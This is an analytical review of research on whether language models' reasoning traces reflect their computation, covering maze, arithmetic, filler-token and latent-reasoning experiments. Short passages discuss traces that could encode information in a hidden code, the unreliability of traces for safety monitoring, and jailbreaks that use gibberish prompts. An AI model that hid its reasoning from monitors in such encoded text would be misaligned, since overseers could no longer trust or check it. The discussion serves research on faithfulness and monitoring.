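Kambhampati and colleagues say their main question is whether the trace leads logically to the answer, not whether it is "human-like". That fits awkwardly with a title about anthropomorphism and with the objection on the project page that the word "thoughts" "conflates token generation with human experience".

Whether a trace is logical and whether it is humanlike are separate questions. A route-finding program's log can be logical without being humanlike, and a person's notes on a crossword can lead nowhere. Some of the group's best-known experiments use mazes and traces in the style of a search algorithm. These traces don't read like a person thinking, so the experiments can test whether a correct answer depends on a correct trace, but not how closely a trace with words like "hmm" resembles human thinking.

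Most of the group's evidence concerns the functional claim that the steps do for the model what they would do for a person. The title, however, attacks the claim that the steps resemble human thought, and the advice about vocabulary applies even to people who use "thinking" only as a convenient label. A reader can accept the evidence and still find the label harmless, or reject much of the evidence and still think "thoughts" is a bad name. A title about taking traces at face value would have suited the argument better.

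The phrase "leads logically to the answer" is ambiguous, because it could describe a trace that is valid or one that is faithful. The critique suggests that the link between the tokens and the computation is spurious. This concerns faithfulness, which checking the steps in the trace cannot settle.

### "Aha" without an internal state

Most of the critique rests on experiments, but one argument relies only on how language models work. When a person says "aha", something in their mind has just changed. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no internal state beyond its text, so its "aha" can't reflect an inner change.

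The premise is largely right. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the text as the only thing that carries information from one step to the next. The numbers the model computes to produce a token last only for that step, apart from stored copies that add no information. The model has no private memory in which to keep a realisation, so another machine running the same model could continue a half-finished trace from a copy of the text.

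But a model with no lasting memory beyond its text can still have internal states that change as the text grows. Let hₜ stand for the model's internal activity after t tokens:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

Although the function f is fixed and hₜ depends only on the text, hₜ can change only slightly from one token to the next for a whole page and then change sharply. Similarly, a simple chess program can assess a game from the current position alone, and its assessment can still swing from winning to losing after one blunder.

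Levy and colleagues offer an analogy that clarifies this point, although they use it for a different purpose. You are trying to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but your memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. Like the model, you have no memory beyond what is on the board. Yet within one interval you might notice a mistake in the algebra and write "wait". You would forget noticing it, but the word would still have marked a realisation.

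The argument is wrong about timing. According to it, the only difference between the model before and after it generates "aha" is an extra token. But a realisation, if there was one, would have come earlier, in the internal activity that made "aha" likely, so the relevant comparison is between that activity and the activity a few tokens before. Such a change would not vanish once the model had chosen the word. In a standard model, later steps draw on much of the internal activity computed at earlier positions, whether the software has stored it or recomputes it, so an insight could influence the text that follows even if "aha" didn't express it.

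The argument would also exclude cases it shouldn't. The model working on the common divisor may well have computed the remainder just before generating "147", and nothing about how the model stores its state rules that out. Yet the only lasting change is again an extra token, so by the same logic "147" couldn't mark the completion of a division.

Some experiments suggest that a model's internal activity before a reflective word is connected to the text after it. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes a small model trained on R1's outputs, in which researchers found internal features that made "wait" more or less likely. When they altered those features, the model moved into different patterns, such as starting again, recalling facts or double-checking. This does not establish whether the model had noticed anything wrong.

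A word can also appear without any change in the model's internal activity. Programs draw tokens at random, so a model that gives "wait" a probability of 2% at some point will produce it there about once in fifty runs, with the same internal activity beforehand each time. A "wait" that marks no such change may still have an effect, because it becomes part of the input. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) makes the general point that generated text is both an output of the model and a cause of its later internal states. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), many occurrences of "wait" fell close to a jump in the probability of the answer, some before it and some after, so the word can't always be a reaction to the jump or always be its cause.

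The structure of a language model means that readers can't take "aha" as proof of a realisation, but it doesn't rule one out. How much they can learn from the word depends on how much more often the model generates it after a real internal change than without one, which researchers have to measure.

### What the advice depends on

Some of the advice Kambhampati and colleagues give researchers would hold even if they were wrong about traces. The table lists their main recommendations and the facts each depends on.

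| Advice | What it depends on | If that turned out to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Say "intermediate tokens", not "thoughts" | Nobody has shown that the tokens work as thoughts do | The neutral name would be accurate but uninformative |
| Evaluate traces and answers separately | A right answer can follow a wrong trace | The separate scores would be redundant |
| Get an outside check on the answer | Models make mistakes | Checking would be a waste of effort |
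| Train traces for performance and explain answers by other means | Making traces readable costs performance | One text could serve both purposes |
| Don't depend on traces for safety monitoring | Traces don't reliably correspond to the model's computation | Monitoring them would be reasonable |

The advice to check answers hardly depends on the critique, since everyone agrees that models make mistakes. The case for evaluating traces and answers separately requires only that they sometimes don't match. But the recommendations on training and monitoring depend on how often traces fail and what is lost by making them readable, both of which are disputed.

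Neutral names have little downside, but one of the authors' own terms isn't entirely neutral. "Intermediate tokens" describes only where the text comes in the sequence. The authors also recommend "derivational trace", which they apply to text from people, conventional programs and language models alike. To derive an answer is to obtain it from earlier steps, so the term suggests the connection between trace and answer that they say nobody has established.

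Outside verification has a more practical limit, which is that many questions, including most requests for advice or judgement, have no test comparable to a program that runs code or checks a formal proof. The authors would like to see more investment in such programs. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason", and not only in fields where someone can verify the result. Where no one can, the advice to check the answer instead of trusting the trace gives a user very little help.

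## Views in between: tokens that do work without describing it

If intermediate tokens raise accuracy but don't have to mean what they appear to mean, they may help the model through something other than their apparent meaning. Researchers have proposed several possibilities.

### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model has learned to write helpful additions to its own prompt. For a task T, a prompt augmentation PA is an added text for which

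P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the added text than without it. Different tasks and different models need different additions, so something has to learn a function that supplies them:

PA = f(T, LLM)

On this view, a reasoning model has learned f during training, and the trace is the output of f. Neither formula requires PA, the added text, to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues cite jailbreaks as support. These are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and some work by adding gibberish or by shuffling and randomly capitalising words. They call the idea speculative, and guess that the added text brings a problem closer to the ones the model was trained on.

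Being closer to familiar problems would help if models work by what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) says that a language model rebuilds a probable completion word by word, whereas a database looks up an exact stored item. The model can therefore produce something close to a familiar solution without retrieving a copy. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this is between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching. He compared writing a trace to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter, although related ones may help.

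Kambhampati also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because that should be "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". Whether it is harder depends on the problem. For example, dividing 1071 by 462 and writing down the remainder is easier than guessing the greatest common divisor of the two numbers. His doubt is more convincing if the description has to cover the model's internal activity, not just the arithmetic.

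The inequality means only that the text helps. It would hold even if the text were a correct calculation that the model used exactly as a person would, so finding such a trace can't refute it. The hypothesis is testable because of its further claims, that the text needn't carry its ordinary meaning and that the model arrives at answers by something like retrieval.

Researchers could test the claim about meaning by changing a number in a model's trace. Suppose they replaced the remainder 147 with 150 and let the model continue. If the answer regularly changed from 21 to 6, which is the greatest common divisor of 462 and 150, the model would be using the number's value. We would not expect that particular error if the words only helped the model recall an answer.

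The retrieval claim implies that accuracy should fall on problems that look unfamiliar, even if their logic is no harder. Kambhampati proposed testing this by making retrieval less effective, which a researcher could do by renaming the objects and actions in a well-known puzzle. Equal accuracy on the original and the disguised version would be evidence against the claim. OpenAI's proof in the unit distance problem is also hard to explain as retrieval, since there was no solution to retrieve. The model might still have assembled the proof from familiar pieces, but then the claim has to specify how far a solution can be from the training text and still count as retrieved.

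Another test is to give one model's trace to a different model. Traces often transfer, even though f depends on the model and an addition that suits one might be useless to another. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tested models with increasingly long portions of another model's trace. When the receiving model had to answer immediately, its gains on AIME problems came largely from traces that already stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, even partial traces improved its accuracy. A transferred trace can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) includes a separate category for such cases.

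The simplest explanation for why one model's partial traces help another is that both models use the text in its ordinary sense. However, models that learned from similar data may also share associations that people don't. *CoT-X* (2025) reports stronger transfer between models of the same family, which would make sense if the transfer depends partly on a shared style or format.

### Text as the state of a computation

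The framework that Levy and colleagues call State over Tokens starts from the fact behind their whiteboard analogy, that only the text carries information from one step to the next. They write the process as

S₀ = the question

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

M is one run of the model, which produces one token, and ⊕ appends that token to the text. A long computation has to leave results in the text for later runs to use, so the text at any point is the computation's current state.

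A state differs from an explanation because it has to contain only what the next step needs. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, multiply each pair and add the results:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

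A program could compute one number at a time and add it to a list. Before it reaches 42, the list is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The program needs all of these numbers to compute 42, and changing one would usually make the result wrong. But the list contains none of the multiplications, and somebody who saw only the list couldn't be sure which rule had produced it. The list might also omit some results. A program that worked out two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would produce the list 1, 5, 42.

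A small change to the program makes the list misleading. Suppose it adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. The list is now 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program still correctly reports 42. A reader who didn't know about the change would think every number was wrong. If they corrected the 15 to 5, the program would read it as −5 and go wrong. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a code for something else.

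The example proves that a computation can depend on text that doesn't explain it, so showing that a trace affects the answer doesn't establish that people can read it as an explanation. The example doesn't show that language models use such codes, and Levy and colleagues give a reason to think they might not. Models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary language, which may make them more likely to store results in words with their usual meanings, and an elaborate code could take extra computation. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language is special in this way.

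They also point out a difficulty with training models to write faithful traces. The text would have to both store what the computation needs and describe the computation. The most efficient state might be repetitive or incomprehensible to people, while a clear account in English might leave out something the model needs.

The text carries state because of how a standard model works, so an experiment on traces is unlikely to show otherwise. The open question is how the model encodes that state.

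### Dots in place of words

Filler tokens are tokens that carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots. Each one gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the internal activity there. Because the dots don't record any intermediate results, researchers can use them to separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of written steps.

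In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short strings of digits, the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, the list 05, 75, 22, 13 passes because 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both columns. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, a model that had to answer immediately got 66% right, close to chance, while one with dots before its answer got 100%.

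In the researchers' account of how this could work, the model adds one pair of strings at each dot, and in the next layer it looks for a third string that completes the sum. At the end, it checks whether any of the dots found a match. The model can handle all the pairs in parallel, without needing one dot's result to compute another's.

Models needed special training to use the dots. Half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had written working that listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Dots also generally didn't help after training on more natural working, in which the result of one step determined what to do next.

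Dots also have a theoretical limit, because a standard model given any reasonable number of them can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations. Written steps can take the model beyond this class, because each result it writes down becomes input for a new run through all of its layers. Dots may therefore replace written steps well when people could divide the steps among themselves, but they do so poorly when each step in a long chain needs the previous result.

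In 2023, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but some later models do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer with just a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% without filler and 51% after a count from 1 to 300. Dots and "lorem ipsum" dummy text worked about as well. But the effect is far from universal. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, and on a separate set of arithmetic problems, counting reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%.

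Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 reasoning tokens. Filler improved its score only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did, and counting to 3,000 helped no more than counting to 300. On these problems, extra token positions alone can't explain most of the benefit of written reasoning.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internal activity of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61% without special training. The researchers converted the models' internal activity at each dot into the token it most favoured. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones.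 When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

To check that the models used this activity, Brauer and colleagues copied it from the dots of one problem to those of another. For systems of equations, this changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% of cases the model gave exactly the first problem's answer. Most of the changes therefore came from disrupting the computation rather than transferring the first problem's answer, but they show that what the model computes at the dots affects its answer.

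When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with dots, its internal activity resembled the computation it does when answering immediately, spread over more positions. When it wrote out the steps, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it, as one would expect if the model were carrying out the steps as it wrote them. So the dots result shows that a model can do useful computation while producing meaningless text, but it isn't evidence that written steps are equally meaningless. The tasks were also simple, with a known sequence of intermediate values, and a long trace from a reasoning model may be different.

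### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also pass on its results without turning them into words. In a standard model, the last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, from which a program picks the next token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues fed the vector back in as the next input without picking a token. They called the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought".

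A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas choosing a word commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues found that this let the model explore several branches of a problem side by side, and that Coconut beat written chains of thought on some logic tasks that require a lot of search. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the method as evidence that an addition to the prompt needn't consist of words.

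The result supports their view on readability but not on meaning. If a vector represents several possible next steps, it has content relevant to the problem, even though nobody can read it without special tools. A later method, CODI, connects the vectors more closely to written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that developers train a CODI model to match the internal activity of a model that writes out its steps. Researchers have tried both methods mostly on small models. The 2026 study used GPT-2 and models with one and four billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial reasoning models.

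Some researchers go further and argue that a model reasons mainly in its internal states, even when it writes a trace. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) defends this as a default assumption, which would be weakened if edits to the text repeatedly influenced the answer more than comparable changes to internal activity, or if extra computation alone produced the same gains. The paper also allows that the text may matter more when a task forces the model to write out its intermediate results. These conditions make the position easier to test than the prompt augmentation hypothesis, although deciding which changes are "comparable" won't be simple.

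### Finding the sentences that steer the answer

These accounts all treat the trace as a whole, but some parts may matter much more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the most influential sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that led to the right answer and one that didn't. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

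To measure the importance of a sentence S, they proceeded as follows:

1. They kept the trace up to and including S and had the model finish it 100 times.
2. They cut the trace just before S and had the model continue 100 times from there, so that it wrote some other sentence T in place of S.
3. They discarded the runs in which T meant much the same as S, as judged by a program that compares sentences.
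4. They compared the final answers in the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

importance(S) = D[p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S)]

Suppose the only answers are 19 and 20, and the model answers 19 in 80% of runs with the sentence but 30% without it. The importance is then about 0.58. If the percentages were the same, it would be zero.

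One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. The chance of a correct final answer rises sharply at this point, long before the model calculates the decimal value, 419,430. It later flags the conflict between 19 and its earlier 20, rechecks the arithmetic and finds the mistake about leading zeros.

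Across the traces, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than those that stated facts or did calculations. Calculations rank highest under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. The two results are compatible. Once the trace includes a plan to convert to decimal, the model will probably do the same calculation whichever sentence comes next, so resampling a line of arithmetic rarely changes the outcome, even though the arithmetic is necessary.

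Kambhampati and colleagues exempt this study from their criticism, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the words hardly matter. The effect of sentence 13 is easy to understand if the sentence proposes a method that the model then follows. A supporter of prompt augmentation could reply that the sentence shifts the model towards a more familiar kind of problem. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to reword the sentence without changing its meaning, but step 3 removes such rewordings.

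The evidence is also limited to twenty traces, though Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting a sentence can make it seem less important than it is, because the model may express the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measured what happens when an idea stays out of the whole trace. A sentence that steers the answer may still misdescribe the computation behind it, as the shifted Catalan numbers do.

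### What each view predicts

The table compares what these views predict will happen when someone edits a trained model's trace and then has the model answer. The first row covers the functional claim that written steps do for the model what they do for a person. Training a new model on swapped traces, where each problem is paired with another problem's trace, is a different kind of test because the model can adapt to them.

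Changing a value and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning are the most useful edits for telling the views apart. Deleting text is less useful because almost every view predicts some loss of accuracy. Any edit can also make the text unlike the model's training data, so a small drop in accuracy after a paraphrase wouldn't prove that the trace contained a code.

| View | Delete the trace | Change a step so that it is wrong | Paraphrase it | Replace it with filler |
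|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps work as they read | Accuracy falls on problems with many steps | The answer is wrong in the way the error implies, unless the model corrects it | Little change | About as bad as deletion |
| Learned prompt augmentation | Accuracy falls | The effect depends on how well the new text works as a prompt, not on whether it is correct | Accuracy may fall although the meaning is the same | Accuracy can hold up if filler happens to suit the model |
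| State over Tokens | Accuracy falls unless the model can rebuild the state | The answer may change, but perhaps not as a reader would expect | Harmless if the state is in the ordinary meaning, harmful if it is in the exact wording | Accuracy falls if later steps need stored results |
| Extra computation only | Accuracy falls | No change | No change if the length is similar | No change if the length is similar |
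| Reasoning mainly in internal states | A smaller loss than from disrupting those states | A smaller effect than a comparable internal change | Little change | A limited loss if the model can do the same work internally |
| Thought anchors | A large loss if key plans go and the model doesn't restore them | A large effect for a plan, usually less for a calculation the model can redo | Little change if the plan survives | The model loses the guidance of its plans |

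## Whether a correct answer needs a correct trace

The critique's best-known evidence comes from small models trained on mazes. Kambhampati's group trained them to write traces in a strict notation where every line is either legal or illegal, because a program can't reliably check pages of ordinary English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used these models to test the common assumptions that a right answer comes with a right trace and that models benefit from training on traces because of what the traces mean.

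### Mazes and a program that checks the trace

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with some walls, a start and a goal. The model reads the layout, writes a trace and then gives a path. The training traces came from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For every cell n on the open list it computes

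f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the number of steps to the goal, ignoring walls. A* closes the cell with the lowest f, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal.

Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The cell above the start, (1, 4), has g = 1 and h = 2, so f = 3. The cell to the left, (0, 3), has g = 1 and h = 4, so f = 5. If both are free, A* explores (1, 4) before (0, 3). Each time A* opens or closes a cell, the trace has a line with the cell's coordinates, g and h.

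The checker replays the model's trace, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the whole trace if any line is malformed, adds a wall cell to the open list, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights, so these examples were their only training on mazes.

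### Right answers with invalid traces

The main model trained on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. It solved 799 of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and all but about 18 of those correct answers had valid traces.

On harder mazes, correct answers often came with invalid traces. Another model was trained on 50,000 mazes for which A* needed between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. It solved 81 of the 500 hardest test mazes, which needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, but only about 42 of those solutions had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanism.

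The low accuracy supports them, since a model that had really learned A* shouldn't fail on five mazes out of six because they are somewhat longer. The figure for validity is less damning than it looks. A trace of 4,250 tokens contains about 850 operations, and one illegal operation makes all of it invalid. If mistakes are independent and happen at rate e, the chance of a valid trace is

(1 − e)⁸⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52

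which gives e ≈ 0.0008, or one mistake in about 1,300 operations. The same estimate for mazes of familiar length is roughly one in 3,500. So the model did become less reliable, but many of the "invalid" traces behind its right answers may have been almost entirely correct.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, found a similar pattern in arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They used iGSM, a collection of school-style word problems generated by a program so that another program can check each step of a solution. They trained a 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. Among the model's correct answers, 0.5% had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% did on problems with 23.

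Of the 750 invalid traces behind right answers at 23 operations, 352 didn't follow the notation and another 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. For example, one problem states that each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees, and both numbers are 21. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands is invalid, although the sum is the same. In 234 of the 377 traces, the mistake was similarly harmless because the wrong input or the step's result had the right value. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Following the arithmetic in these 353 traces still gives the right answer, so they are no evidence that the model bypassed its trace.

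Puduppully and colleagues also counted the wrong answers, so their results show how well a valid trace predicts a right answer. At 23 operations, the model got 1,626 of 1,735 problems right (94%) when its trace was valid and 750 of 2,361 right (32%) when its trace was invalid. Always answering zero would score about 15%. A valid trace was therefore still a strong sign of a right answer on the hardest problems, although a smaller share of right answers had valid traces than on easier problems.

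About half of the 750 invalid traces contained no malformed lines, undefined names or arithmetic errors. A reader without a checker can find the mistakes in these traces only by comparing each step with the problem.

### Training on another maze's trace

Even a perfect match between right answers and valid traces wouldn't prove that the answers depend on the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the search traces between mazes in the training data but kept each maze's correct path. A model trained on these examples learned to write a search trace for a different maze and then solve the one it was given.

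On Wilson mazes, a model trained on answers alone got 10.0% right. A model trained with correct traces got 79.9%, and one trained with swapped traces got 83.3%, although none of the traces it produced was valid.

The gap was larger for models trained on mazes like those in Searchformer, an earlier project, where walls are placed at random and loops are allowed. On cave-like "Drunkard" mazes, which neither model had seen in training, the model trained on correct traces solved 62.1% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%. When the researchers repeated the training from different random weights, the figures were 66.3% and 87.8%.

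Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that what matters may be "a consistent pattern in the training data" rather than the meaning of the trace. The result shows that a model can improve on these mazes without learning to carry out the search it writes down, but the model trained on correct traces may still use them.

The idea of consistency comes from another set of runs, in which Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy dipped and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The models solved 64.7% of Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters.

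We would also expect this dip if models use traces that are useful. A model trained on only one kind of trace can learn a single way of answering, either relying on correct traces or disregarding unrelated ones. A model trained on both kinds has to learn both ways from the same number of examples, and to tell when each applies. In the half-swapped model, 81% of the right answers came with valid traces, although only half of its training traces had matched their mazes. This is consistent with the model relying on its trace when the trace matched the maze, but doesn't prove that it did.

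### How an unrelated trace could help

A trace may help by providing extra computation, since it gives the model thousands more positions at which to work on the maze before it answers, much as filler tokens do. Mazes without loops suit this kind of work because a program can solve one by repeatedly blocking off dead ends, including the new ones this creates, until only the route is left. It can process many cells at the same time. A model might do something similar internally while it writes about a different maze.

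The benefit could also come entirely from training. Adding a trace to a training example gives the model thousands of tokens to predict besides the path, and even a trace from the wrong maze contains information about which cells are neighbours and how distance works on a grid. The model could learn this geometry from the traces without using them when it answers.

An experiment could separate these two explanations. Researchers would train a model on swapped traces, including a few examples with dots or nothing in place of the trace so that it has seen those formats, and then test it in all three. If accuracy held up without a trace, the benefit would have come from training. If accuracy collapsed without a trace but recovered with dots, the model would have needed the extra token positions.

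Neither explanation accounts for the swapped model's large lead on unfamiliar mazes. A simple explanation is that the model with correct traces has to write a search log that fits the unfamiliar maze, while the swapped model can write the same kind of log as always. Across the five types of test maze, 31% of the responses from the Searchformer-style model with correct traces failed the check because of malformed lines, compared with 4% for the swapped model. If a model depends on its trace, a malformed trace should make its answer less likely to be correct. The swapped model's better score on Drunkard mazes may therefore mean that the other model was using its trace.

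### Attempts to repeat the result

The swapped traces helped far less in later tests, two of them by members of the same group. In a test reported in the appendix to *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces in plain English. Puduppully and colleagues trained their small arithmetic model on swapped solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

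| Model and test | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, Wilson mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson mazes | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Drunkard mazes | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Small model, arithmetic, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Small model, arithmetic, 20 operations | 18.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 |

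Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on swapped traces made it much more accurate, which is why Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with their main finding. But fine-tuning on answers alone did at least as well on every kind of maze except one, where both scored below 1%, so the swapped traces added essentially nothing. Correct traces, however, raised accuracy on mazes with long corridors by about 21 percentage points.

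In arithmetic, the model did worse with swapped traces than with no trace. It could still solve nearly every problem of up to four operations while writing out the solution to a different problem, so on easy problems the trace can contribute nothing to the answer. But by 20 operations, its accuracy was close to what it would get by always answering zero.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two subjects differ in how much work must be done in sequence. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same size, whereas a longer arithmetic problem adds steps that depend on earlier results. An unrelated trace, like a row of dots, doesn't record those results.

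They also tried milder damage, scrambling the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace and leaving the rest intact. With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, the model was as accurate as with clean traces, even on longer problems, yet no trace passed the checker. With 30% scrambled, it got 75% of 15-operation problems right, compared with 25% with no trace. A trace can therefore be useful without being valid. However, these traces still contained much of the correct calculation, and accuracy fell as the researchers scrambled more of it.

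### Wrong facts in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, moved the test to ordinary language. They fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. One passage lists a man's jobs, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace contains the relation between the two jobs, "during", and the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers chose a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. A model trained on the incorrect traces output a fact about a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, followed by the correct answer, the museum.

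On this set of questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 52.9% correctly after training on correct traces and 63.9% after training on incorrect ones. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this as a case where training on incorrect traces led to higher accuracy.

The same model got 60.3% right after training on answers alone, so even correct traces had lowered its accuracy. It could find the answer in the passage without a trace, so the traces provided no benefit that errors in them could reduce. Traces did help this model on a different set of questions, drawn from Bing searches, and correct ones helped more. It got 3.4% right with answers only, 20.3% with incorrect traces and 26.3% with correct ones. Most of the gain therefore came even when the traces had the wrong facts in them, perhaps because they taught the model what an answer should look like.

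On the questions about jobs and dates, the two small models trained on irrelevant facts still picked out the relevant fact in 57% and 74% of cases, so training had not fully disconnected their traces from the problem.

Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. As worded, that is a share of all the problems, including those with wrong traces, rather than the success rate after a correct trace. For the two models trained with incorrect traces, they found no statistically significant association between a correct trace and a correct answer, and concluded that the two were independent. But failing to find an association doesn't establish that none exists, and the result for one of the models was fairly close to significance. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly better with correct traces than with incorrect ones (82.0% to 79.3%),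 and slightly better still with answers alone.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

Critics also cite an experiment on a much larger model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long traces from the reasoning model QwQ, and measured its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the original traces raised it from 56.7% to 66.3%. Then they damaged the traces in various ways:

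| Change to the training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| Only traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

The model seems to have coped remarkably well with nonsense arithmetic until every digit was random. But random errors leave a trail that a model can follow. If a program replaces 70% of digits with a random digit from 0 to 9, the original digit survives with probability

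0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each of the nine wrong digits turns up with probability 0.07. The right digit is still by far the most common one in its place, so a model that learned these frequencies would usually favour it. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely and there is nothing left to learn. This would explain why accuracy holds up at 70% and collapses at 100%. It also means that the model trained on corrupted digits may have written mostly correct digits in its own traces. Anyone who wants to use this experiment as evidence that models can work with wrong numbers would have to check those traces first.

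The results of changing the order or origin of the steps support the opposite conclusion. Shuffling the steps eliminated the entire benefit of fine-tuning. Using steps from other traces, the closest equivalent here to a swapped trace, left the model 12 points worse than before fine-tuning, and worse than having no steps at all. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

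Li and colleagues sum this up as "structure, not content". They use "content" for the details within a step and "structure" for the logical connections between steps. Those connections are much of what a reader would call the meaning of an argument. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the results on faulty arithmetic in their position paper but don't discuss the damage from breaking up the structure.

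### What reinforcement learning does to validity

Reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning, lets a model drop whatever doesn't help it reach the right answer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with GRPO. In the Searchformer-style model with correct traces, the number of right answers on 1,000 familiar mazes rose from 562 to 891, but the number of right answers with valid traces fell from about 456 (81%) to 387 (43%).

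With GRPO, the Wilson model's correct answers rose from 799 to 896, and the share of those with valid traces rose from 97% to 98%. So GRPO doesn't reliably improve or reduce validity. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy without ever writing a valid trace.

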